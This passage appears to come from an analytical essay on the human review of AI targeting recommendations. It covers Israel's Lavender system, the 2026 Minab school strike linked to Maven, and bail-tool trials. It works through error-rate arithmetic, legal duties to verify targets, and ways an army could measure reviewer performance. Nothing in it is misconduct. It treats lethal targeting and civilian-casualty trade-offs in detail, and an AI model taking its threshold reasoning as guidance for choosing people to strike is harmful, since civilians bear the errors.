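Because the staff sampled people the machine had already flagged, the reported 10% is the share of nominations that were wrong. The machine's precision was therefore 90%, which already reflects how rare militants are in Gaza. Mistaking the 10% for a false-positive rate and multiplying it by the whole population would give about 230,000 wrongly marked people, six times the number of people on the list.

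If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 were wrong. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.17% among some 2.2 million residents who were not militants. This is only an illustration, and the rate depends on whom one counts. If only men of fighting age were likely to be marked, and they make up a quarter of the population, the rate among them is about 0.7%.

The sum also shows how accurate the software must have been if the sample was right. If Gaza had 40,000 militants, the odds that a random resident was one of them were about 1 to 57, and a flag had to raise those odds to 9 to 1. That takes a likelihood ratio of about 500, compared with 90 for the better machine in the invented example. Years of intensive surveillance might have made the software that accurate, or a lenient check might have made it look that accurate. Abraham doesn't report what evidence the staff used to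 check the sample. If they relied on the same phone records as the machine, they would have counted the taxi driver as a correct nomination.

Sampling error is a smaller concern. With a sample of 300, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 93%, which would mean 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names on the full list.

The changing threshold could matter much more, because the army accepted lower ratings after the staff tested the list. Suppose the 90% figure applied to a list of 20,000 people, and the army then lowered the threshold until the list reached 37,000. If there were 40,000 militants and the score distributions were similar to those in the earlier examples, about 11,000 of the 37,000 people would be wrongly listed, or nearly 30%. Nobody outside the army knows how long the list was when the staff took their sample.

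### How long analysts looked

B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the person was a man, and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human". If he confirmed that the target was a man, he had permission to bomb once someone had assessed the likely harm to bystanders.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account, telling the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that they used no AI to predict whether a person was a terrorist. In a longer statement, updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike. Under these rules, a person's presence in the database can never be the only reason to treat him as a target.

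A recorded lecture is hard to reconcile with the denial that the software makes predictions. In it, a Unit 8200 officer identified as "Colonel Yoav" described using machine learning in 2021 for "finding new terrorists", according to the Guardian's *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI*. Abraham obtained the slides and reports that the colonel said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, while people made the decisions. The tool he described closely resembles Lavender, though that doesn't prove it was the same one.

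The claim about review is harder to assess. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, state in a footnote that early reports of reviewers having only seconds were "likely incorrect". They cite Dwoskin's 2024 Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

| | Abraham's sources | The Washington Post's sources | IDF statements |
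|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | A rating from 1 to 100 | A percentage score | Cross-referenced records |
| Time spent on a nomination | About 20 seconds | 3 minutes to 5 hours | No figure |
| Evidence required | That the target was male | One human source instead of two; at times only that the target was male | An analyst's independent examination |

The Post's investigation therefore contradicts the idea that every review took seconds, but it doesn't show that the original report was wrong. One of the Post's sources independently described the male-only check. Another, a soldier, said that poorly trained colleagues in the army's Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Kahn and colleagues have better support for their claim that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. B.'s account is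 consistent with that claim, since he describes an error rate the army knew about and tolerated.

Practice probably varied. The officers Abraham interviewed described checks on alleged junior militants after the army had approved the lists, while the Post's range covers recommendations from both Lavender and the Gospel, a system that suggests buildings, tunnels and other sites. Neither investigation reports what share of people got the short check. The IDF's statements describe what procedures require, but units can ignore those procedures.

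Staff numbers alone don't explain why checks lasted 20 seconds. At that rate, checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours of work. The Post reports that around 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre early in the war. If all of them had worked only on this list for eight hours a day, they could have finished the 20-second checks in under an hour, or spent 30 minutes on each name and finished in eight days. In practice it would have taken longer, because they had other targets to examine and the list kept changing. One of Abraham's sources, who defended the short checks, said that a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time. B. described constant pressure from above to supply more targets.

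The Post's finding about human sources may matter more than the minutes spent on review. Before the war, the army required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender. Suppose that each source would confirm 90% of true nominations and 10% of false ones, independently of the machine and of each other. Requiring two sources would leave about 37 of the 3,700 wrong names on the list, requiring one would leave 370, and requiring none would leave them all. Requiring two would also remove about 6,300 real militants from the list, compared with 3,300 for one, so an army in a hurry might accept one source instead of two. A person familiar with the practice told the Post that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but that units sometimes cut all of it.

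Senior commanders could not easily make up for a missing check. Former officials told the Post that the reports reaching commanders didn't show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander who wanted to be stricter with the algorithm's recommendations would not have known which ones they were.

### What a check of the target's sex can catch

The 20-second check had a little value. The army assumed that neither military wing had women in its ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. B. said he could tell from a voice whether a person was a woman. The test is quick, uses evidence that may be separate from the rating, and removes almost no correct nominations.

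The check's value depends on how many of the wrong nominations were women. If half were, the check would have removed 1,850 people and raised precision from 90% to 94.7%. If one in ten were, precision would have risen to 90.9%. If the staff had already excluded women before they measured the 10% error rate, the check would have added nothing. In every case, it would have approved all the men the machine marked by mistake, including the taxi driver.

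B. said that officers did fuller checks at first and dropped them after seeing that the system was usually right. Experiments on automation bias and on expected frequency would predict this change. But his account isn't good evidence that either bias was at work, because the army reportedly told officers to treat the machine's decision much like an order. Training officers to resist automation bias would achieve little unless their commanders also let them reject people the system had nominated.

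### What "error" leaves out

The 10% counts only people who were not affiliated with Hamas, so it leaves out people whom the checkers considered affiliated but who never fought. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on their communication patterns will search for people with similar patterns. Another source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary, or who has left the organisation, should count as an operative, and the army could lower its measured error rate by counting such people.

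A strike can also hit somebody else even when the nomination is right. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or an unrelated man. A checker who looked up only the phone's original owner would find a militant and record the nomination as correct. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", tracked when a marked man entered his family's house. Abraham reports that the man had sometimes left before the bomb fell.

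The error rate also excludes bystanders. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says that it assesses each strike individually. Ten strikes on marked men would include one man marked by mistake, and if the lower figure is right, the rules would have permitted up to 150 bystander deaths. This is not an estimate of how many people died, but it shows that the error rate measures only a small part of the possible harm.

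Software also estimated how many bystanders were present. A soldier told the Post that his unit used a program to plan strikes on about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program divided the number of phones near a cell tower by the number of people thought to live in the district, and showed a green light if the result was 25% or less. This method misses children and anyone whose phone is off, and it applies a district's average to individual houses. If 20% of the residents remain and each family has stayed together, one house in five is full. The program would then show a green light for all 50 houses, and striking them would hit about ten full ones.

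### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts range from about 150 to 180.

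The school was on the target list because a Defense Intelligence Agency database still classified the building as a military facility, according to Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, a digest of an essay on the strike. Nobody had updated the entry after the building became a school.

An American intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the note never reached the people preparing the target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found the two central failures were the overlooked note and computer systems that did not exchange information.

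In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The cuts had hit the office responsible for protecting civilians, and the military was relying on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. Erfan's newsletter openly opposes the Trump administration, but the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) also lists old intelligence, late image updates and too much trust in AI among the causes Bloomberg reported. Both rely on Bloomberg, so they confirm what it published but not whether its sources were right.

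A final check before the strike should have caught the outdated record. In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said such a check should establish whether the site is still a military target and whether civilians are there. He said none of this had happened. Bryant was commenting from outside and inferring this from the result, but his account fits what the investigators reportedly found.

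### People or software

Accounts of the strike differ on how much AI was to blame. Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System, the American military's targeting software, had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, accepted that AI had helped with targeting but believed a person had made the final decision. Former officials said in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed during the war and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

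These claims are compatible. Software can recommend a site because a database calls it military, and a person can then approve the recommendation after seeing the same entry. The software would have worked as designed and a person would have made the decision, but nobody would have checked whether the entry was correct. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind the strike, but that it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement.

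"Overreliance on AI" could also mean several things here. An approver might have seen contrary evidence and followed the software anyway, an error of commission. She might have assumed that the software would warn her of any problem and been reassured when no warning appeared, an error of omission. Or her institution might have cut the staff who used to look for such problems, in which case the note would have been missing however sceptical she was. The published accounts fit the last two better than the first, because the contrary evidence was in a system that wasn't connected to the one used for targeting.

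The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry. It began investigating in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released any results, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. On 23 October, the inquiry was still unpublished and the role of AI unresolved.

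### Why better detection would not have saved the school

According to the reports, the school was already on a list of military sites, and its entry had gone out of date. Most sites on the list were probably genuine, so low base rates probably don't explain the strike, as they would if software had searched every building in southern Iran for barracks and mistaken a school for one.

The number of errors of this kind depends on when somebody last checked the sites, not on the software's threshold. Suppose that 1% of military sites pass into civilian use each year, a figure invented for illustration. If nobody has checked a list of 1,000 sites for ten years, about 96 of them are now civilian. If somebody checked every site within the past year, at most about 10 are.

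More time spent on the same entry would probably not have helped either. The approver needed a recent image or the other analyst's note.

When nearly every site on a list is a genuine target, a converted building is rare, and the experiments on expected frequency suggest that a reviewer will often miss it. But no published evidence shows that a reviewer at Minab looked at signs of a school and overlooked them.

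### Maven's speed and accuracy

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. According to Democracy Now!, Google was an early partner but withdrew after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir took over. By 2024, the American military had used Maven to find enemy positions around the Red Sea, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials as saying that Maven identified high-priority targets in the Iran war and helped choose the weapons. The version in use included Anthropic's Claude model, according to The Decoder.

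O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets within a month, an average of more than 400 a day. If just one target in 1,000 were a converted civilian building struck by mistake, the first month would have included 13 of them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the head of the agency that analyses American satellite imagery, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. He described Maven as "choosing and dismissing targets", so reviewers don't see the targets it dismisses.

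Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success. The number of strikes doesn't measure their accuracy either.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. As Air Force Times summarises them, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It had trouble with snow, dense foliage, decoys and desert terrain that changes with the weather. These figures describe software from before the Iran war, and computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so they can't show how well Maven performed in 2026.

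It is also unclear whether the 60% was a detection rate or precision. If it was precision, a reviewer who correctly judged 84% of true nominations and 84% of false ones could have raised it from 60% to 89%, or from 30% to 69% in bad conditions. This assumes that the reviewer's errors were independent of the software's. They probably weren't, because snow makes an image harder for a person to read too.

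Recognising a building is a separate task from knowing what people now use it for. Even perfect object recognition would not have prevented the strike in Minab unless somebody had used it on a recent image.

### Before and after in Somalia

Researchers who can't see the review itself can still study whether strikes harm more civilians after an army adopts such software. Somalia is a plausible place to study this because the US has carried out strikes there for almost two decades and the research group Airwars has documented them throughout. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts 302 declared American actions since 2007. It estimates that 91 to 167 civilians died in 37 incidents where it rates the local reporting as fair or US forces have confirmed the harm. US forces acknowledge five civilian deaths.

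Airwars' lower estimate is 18 times the official number, and its higher estimate is 33 times. A comparison over time therefore has to use the same source and the same standard of evidence. If researchers used official figures for the early years and local reports for the later ones, they would find a large increase even if the true number had stayed the same.

Small numbers are another obstacle. Suppose an army carried out 100 strikes before adopting the software and 100 afterwards, and credible reports of civilian deaths followed 12 of the first 100 and 18 of the second. That would be a 50% increase, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

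Even with enough strikes to rule out chance, a before-and-after comparison captures the combined effect of everything that changed at the same time. A new government may loosen the rules on civilian harm, commanders may move from isolated camps to towns, and local reporters may gain or lose access. The software would be a more likely cause if civilian harm rose in Somalia but not in another country where the same rules had changed and the software was absent. The rise would also have to come after analysts started using the software, since strikes may become deadlier months before then.

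Such a comparison can show that a whole targeting system has become more or less dangerous to civilians, but not whether reviewers became worse at rejecting false nominations. A strike that kills a real fighter and his family adds to the civilian toll even though the nomination was correct. A taxi driver killed after being mistaken for a fighter may appear among the 3,192 to 4,877 militants reportedly killed, and so not count as a civilian.

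Outsiders often can't establish which strikes involved AI. After an American strike on 2 February 2024 killed a young man, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the mistake. A military spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting. This may be true, but nobody can check it without the targeting records. If researchers compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't and misclassify some of them, any real difference between the two groups will usually look smaller than it is.

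### What approvals can't reveal

Suppose two armies each receive 1,000 nominations and approve 900. In the first army, 900 of the nominations are true, and the reviewers reject the 100 that are false. In the second, only 600 are true, and the reviewers reject 100 at random, so the army strikes about 360 people or places by mistake. Both armies have a rejection rate of 10%, and both can truthfully say that a human approved every target.

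Confirmed outcomes would distinguish these armies, but only if the confirmation comes from new evidence. An army that decides whether a dead man was a fighter by rechecking his phone records will mostly confirm its own list. Captured membership files, interviews with people who knew him, or an armed group's own death notices would be better tests, though each has gaps and some come from people with motives to mislead. The army would also need to follow up a sample of the people its reviewers rejected to learn how many real fighters they had removed from the list.

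The public has a precision figure for Lavender from one early sample, but no figure for how many nominations analysts rejected. A rejection rate close to zero among nominated men would support B.'s account, while a substantial rate would support the IDF's claim that analysts examined each case independently. The IDF could publish the rejection rate without naming a target or describing how the software works.

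The public knows of one error that got through at Minab, but not how many similar errors reviewers stopped. If they removed 50 converted buildings from the first day's list and missed only the school, they caught 98% of such errors, but if they removed none, they caught 0%.

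## How to tell whether review amounts to control

An army could truthfully say that a human approved every target even if its reviewers stopped no errors. International law requires more than approval. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Under Article 52, schools, houses and places of worship are likewise presumed not to be in use for military action if there is doubt.

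The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but Wolf (2025) writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify probably binds all states as customary law. Under a 2023 revision to the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders must presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

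### Verification before and after the machine's list

Wolf argues that the duty to verify begins long before the approval of a target, the stage at which it is usually discussed. An army first decides which class of people it may lawfully attack, such as active members of an armed group. It then chooses how to sort people into members and non-members, picks the features to look for, and applies them to each person. If it doesn't know where a listed man is, someone must later establish that the man at a certain address is the man on the list. In Wolf's view, care at one stage is wasted if the army is careless at another. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken it for another building, and care in deciding whether that other building was a lawful target could not have corrected the mistake.

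A mistake at any of these stages could put the invented taxi driver on the list. The army might count drivers as members, rely on phone records alone, or treat frequent changes of handset as a sign of membership. Wolf calls such signs proxy features, because changing handsets only correlates with something that makes a person a lawful target. Carrying munitions for the group, by contrast, could itself be the legal reason for attacking him.

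Wolf describes two ways in which a reviewer can catch the machine's mistakes. She can look at some of the same data and ask whether the result seems right, or she can check a feature that the machine didn't use. Wolf doubts that she could retrace a calculation built on many proxies in the time a military operation allows. The reported check that a target in Gaza was male is an example of the second kind, although a weak one. (Wolf uses the press reports about Lavender as an illustration and takes no position on whether they are accurate.)

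An army only has to take precautions that are feasible. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as slower operations or more missed fighters. Weighing these requires numbers, so Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often the system is wrong. Suppose a better model would halve the errors on a list of 1,000 names. It would remove 100 wrongly listed people if 20% of the names are wrong, but only five if 1% are. In the second case, the army might lawfully decide that the delay isn't worth it.

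In those examples, errors are measured as a share of the list, but Wolf defines the rate of false positives as a share of the non-targets. The two figures differ greatly when targets are rare. A legal adviser who hears that a system has "a 1% rate of false positives" can't judge feasibility without knowing what the 1% is a share of.

### Whether an error rate can settle doubt

The protocol sets no probability at which doubt ends, and neither does Wolf. Some lawyers oppose setting one. They argue that the law depends on what a reasonable commander would conclude from the information available, that this conclusion varies with the danger and the time, and that a published figure of 90% would be treated as permission to be wrong one time in ten. States have also preferred words to numbers. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only where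 "substantial doubt" remains after the commander's assessment.

Others want thresholds to be stated, because software that flags people above a certain score already uses one. Wolf writes that a commander must quantify both the civilians wrongly listed and the fighters missed, and weigh one against the other. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, notes that the right threshold for face recognition depends on how controlled the conditions are, whether a person supervises the system and how sensitive the setting is. These factors justify using different thresholds in different settings, but not leaving them unstated.

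Any threshold also implies a judgement about harm. If a commander thinks that killing a civilian is k times as bad as letting a fighter go, and weighs nothing else, he should approve a strike only when the probability that the man is a fighter exceeds

k / (k + 1)

At 90%, k is 9, and at 99% it is 99. Someone who treats the presumption as absolute would reject this trade, but an army that attacks people on a list known to contain errors is making it anyway.

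The lawyers who resist numbers have a good point that an error rate for a whole list can't show that any one man is a lawful target. Suppose a list of 1,000 names is 90% correct. It might contain 800 people who are each 99% likely to be fighters and 200 who are each only 54% likely. There is plainly doubt about those 200, and the reviewer's job is to find them, but they can't be identified from the average.

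A list's error rate can show that the review procedure is inadequate. If half of the names are wrong and the reviewer has nothing that separates the right ones from the wrong ones, there is doubt about everyone on the list. Wolf suggests that using a system with an extremely high rate of false positives, which its operators do not correct, may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the protocol forbids.

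### Compared with people working alone

Defenders of targeting software say that its error rate should be compared with the error rate of people working without it, not with zero. This is reasonable, but the comparison could favor either method. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a software-assisted method must list more civilians than an unassisted one. If the software-assisted method lists fewer, the duty to verify is an argument for using it. If it lists more, the army may have to return to the slower method, depending on the military disadvantage of doing so.

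Nobody outside the armies knows the error rate of people choosing targets without AI. The Belgrade embassy bombing shows that they can make terrible mistakes, but one disaster doesn't give a rate. A fair comparison would also need similar targets. According to the Israeli officers who described Lavender, the army's earlier human checks concerned senior commanders. The army probably knew far more about them than about junior members, so a low error rate for commanders would be weak evidence of how well the same analysts would have done with 37,000 junior names.

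Even a fair comparison of error rates can mislead if the software also increases the number of strikes. Suppose analysts working alone approve 50 targets a month, 6% of them wrong. With software, they approve 1,000, 3% of them wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of people wrongly targeted has risen from 3 to 30. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on what the additional 920 or so correct strikes achieved, which an error rate doesn't measure.

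In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, points out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who act as checks on one another. If the software replaces most of them, the army should compare one approver and a machine with the whole staff they replaced.

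### What American policy covers

The Pentagon last revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The president ordered an update in June 2026, and it was still pending in July, according to Just Security.

The Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that only recommends names therefore appears to fall outside it, even if an aircraft later bombs the people named. The law of war still binds whoever approves and carries out the strike, but the directive's rules on testing and review don't apply to the software that produced the names. International talks on lethal autonomous weapons may leave the same gap. The Congressional Research Service notes that the talks have produced no agreed definition of such weapons. A definition based on attacking without human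 intervention would exclude a system that only nominates targets.

Congress has considered closing the gap in the American rules. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the subcommittee's text of May 2026, would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive and related policies. The revised policies would have to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including systems for developing targets. Clark called this a "big change". The policies would also need rules on operators' ability to intervene, keeping decisions traceable, and testing and training proportionate to the risk. Until 2032, the Pentagon would report twice a year on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended. The section sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't require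 anyone to measure how well the reviewers perform.

The full House committee approved its version of the bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the Senate committee finished its own six days later. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate text would write the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* finds that the bill doesn't detail what such judgment would look like.

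Two of the Senate committee's less prominent requirements could matter more. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A false nomination that an analyst catches would ordinarily be called a near miss. If the repository included such cases, the Pentagon could count the errors its reviewers had stopped, a figure missing for the first day of the war in Iran.

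These proposals were still unsettled on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include guardrails in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

### Conditions that an army can measure

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether review is "appropriate" or "meaningful" is hard to audit, but evidence on reviewers suggests four conditions an army could check.

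| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Share of approvals that rest on a record the machine did not use |
| Enough time | Errors caught on similar files under different time limits |
| Authority to refuse | Share of rejections that superiors reverse |
| Effect on the list | Shares of true and of false nominations approved |

An army can count how often reviewers reverse the machine's nominations, and how often they consult records it didn't use, without knowing who was really a fighter, so these measures are practical in a war. But good results on them don't guarantee that review removes errors, because a reviewer with an hour, a second source and full authority could still be fooled. Only the last measure shows whether review improved the list.

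Andersin calls for enough time to verify the machine's output, but no number of minutes is enough for every file. If analysts catch the same share of errors in ten minutes as in thirty, the extra twenty are probably wasted. If that share is low, the problem is more likely the evidence in the file than the time allowed.

A reviewer's authority can matter as much as her skill. Suppose the good reviewer from the earlier examples approves 90% of true nominations and 10% of false ones, but her superiors, under pressure for more targets, restore 80% of the names she rejects without looking at her reasons. The army then approves 98% of the true nominations and 82% of the false ones. The reviewer's likelihood ratio is 9, but the ratio for the whole procedure is 1.2. Testing the reviewer alone would not reveal this, so an army has to test the decision that leads to the strike.

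How far above one the likelihood ratio must be also depends on the list. Raising precision from 90% to 95% takes a ratio of about 2.1, and raising it to 99% takes 11. For the list of 10,890 names, of which 8.3% were correct, reaching 99% would take a ratio of about 1,100. No plausible human check of a file achieves that, so the army would need a better list, several independent sources or a less drastic use for the names.

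### What an approval rate can rule out

The approval rate couldn't distinguish the two armies that each approved 900 of 1,000 nominations, because it mixes three unknown quantities:

share approved = (precision × share of true approved) + [(1 − precision) × share of false approved]

An outsider who knows only the left side can't work out the rest. Someone who also has a separate estimate of the machine's precision can at least calculate the most that review could have achieved:

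share of errors caught ≤ share rejected / (1 − precision)

If 10% of the nominations are wrong and the reviewers reject 2% of them all, they have caught at most a fifth of the errors, even if every rejection was right. A very high approval rate can therefore show that review is weak, once the machine's error rate is known. Reviewers who reject more may still be rejecting the wrong people, so a lower approval rate doesn't prove that review is good.

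### Planting nominations with known answers

An army can estimate how often a reviewer approves true and false nominations by mixing test cases, which are files with known answers, in with her real ones. She shouldn't be able to tell which files are tests. If she approves 45 of 50 true test cases and 5 of 50 false ones, her estimated likelihood ratio is 9, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 21.

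A hundred files are thus enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who approves false nominations as often as correct ones, but too few to estimate closely what share of her approvals will be correct. If she reviewed the list of 10,890, that share could be anywhere from 26% to 65%. To show with 95% confidence that she approves fewer than 1% of false nominations, the army would have to plant about 300 of them and see her reject every one.

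In a war, a planted name could reach the people who plan strikes. The army would need a reliable way to remove it after the reviewer's decision, and it would be safer to use invented identities or people who are no longer in the area. The planted files also need to resemble the machine's real errors, because files of random residents would be too easy to reject. A real taxi driver whom the machine had wrongly flagged would be ideal, but the army would first have to discover the error. Interviews with detainees whom it later cleared could supply some such cases.

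The test can also change what it measures. Adding 50 true and 50 false files to a queue of 1,000 with 100 errors raises the share of errors from 10% to nearly 14%. Reviewers who notice the increase may become stricter, so they could do better on the test than in their normal work. The extra files would also take 50 hours to review at half an hour each, at a time when commanders want more targets.

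### Reviewing a sample again

An army can instead give a random sample of finished files to a second analyst who doesn't know the first decision or the machine's score. The simplest measure, how often the two agree, is a poor one. If each approves 95% of files at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

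Agreement of 92% would give a kappa of only 0.16 here, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Even a high kappa would show only that the analysts are consistent with each other, not that they are right, since both may approve the taxi driver for the same reason.

Re-review is more informative if the second analyst has better evidence, such as a new human source, and if the sample includes rejected files. Suppose reviewers approved 900 of 1,000 nominations. A second team investigates 200 of the approved people and finds that 20 are not members, then investigates all 100 of the rejected people and finds that 60 are not members. At these rates, the reviewers approved about 90 people who are not members and rejected 40 who are.

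| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 810 | 90 |
| Rejected | 40 | 60 |

The reviewers approved 95% of the members and 60% of the non-members, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Their review raised precision from 85% to 90%. If the second team had looked only at approved files, it would have found the 10% error rate but not whether the reviewers had changed it.

Blinding the second analyst is difficult in war. She may know that her own side killed the man, which would give her a reason to find that he was a fighter. The army could give her the file as it stood before the strike, but this requires the kind of records the Senate committee proposed. New evidence is harder to get, because sources disappear and a dead man can't be questioned. Sampling before the strike avoids some of these problems but delays action against the people in the sample.

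### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

The most direct way to find out what a machine adds to human decisions is to show its advice in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula then combines the scores with some local policy choices to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

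The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the assessment. The arrested people didn't know whether the judge had seen it, so the assessment could affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision. The interim results cover the first 12 months of the 30-month trial, with one year of follow-up.

| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
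| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge disagreed with the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the tool somewhat more often after seeing its advice but made errors at the same rate, so more agreement with a machine is a poor measure of better decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as an error if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then behaved badly.

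For missed court dates and new violent crime, following the tool in every case would have led to a significantly higher error rate than the judge's decisions did, whether or not the judge saw the assessment. The tool recommended cash bail too often, particularly for non-white people, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no such racial disparity in the judge's decisions. The human decision did change outcomes in this court. The judge could refuse the advice and often did, and probably learned things at the hearing that the tool's short list of factors left out.

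The result is interim and comes from one county, so the advice may have had a small effect that the trial couldn't detect. The error rate also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so someone who worried much more about new crimes than about unnecessary bail would object less to the tool's harshness.

### Learning the truth on only one side of the decision

Some outcomes in the trial were also missing. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers can't calculate the judge's full error rate. Random assignment still lets them calculate the difference in error rates between the two groups.

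Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without advice, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. With advice, he gives them to 740, of whom 605 behave well and 135 don't. That is 15 fewer mistaken releases. Because the researchers assigned cases at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well. Five more of these people received signature bonds with advice, so five fewer must have faced unnecessary bail. Advice therefore prevented about 20 errors per 1,000 cases, although nobody knows how many errors remain.

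The same subtraction could work for targeting, with the sides reversed. If an army could establish the status of everyone its analysts approved, it would know how many true and false approvals each group had made. Two random groups of files should contain the same number of fighters, so the difference in true approvals would also give the difference in wrongly rejected fighters, without the army having to investigate the people it rejected.

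This trial would compare analysts who see the machine's score with analysts who don't. Measuring the effect of review itself requires comparing the machine's list before and after the analysts have worked on it. An army can estimate the machine's own precision by keeping a copy of the unreviewed list and investigating a random sample of the names before anyone acts on them. No army should strike an unreviewed list to find out how accurate it is.

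Several assumptions that held in the Wisconsin trial might not hold in a war. One is that the score affects the outcome only through the analyst's decision. If the people planning the strike can also see the score, it could affect the outcome directly. Another is that advice in one case doesn't influence decisions in the next, which the face-matching experiments give reason to doubt. An army could reduce this second problem by keeping each analyst in the same condition for every file, but it would then need many analysts.

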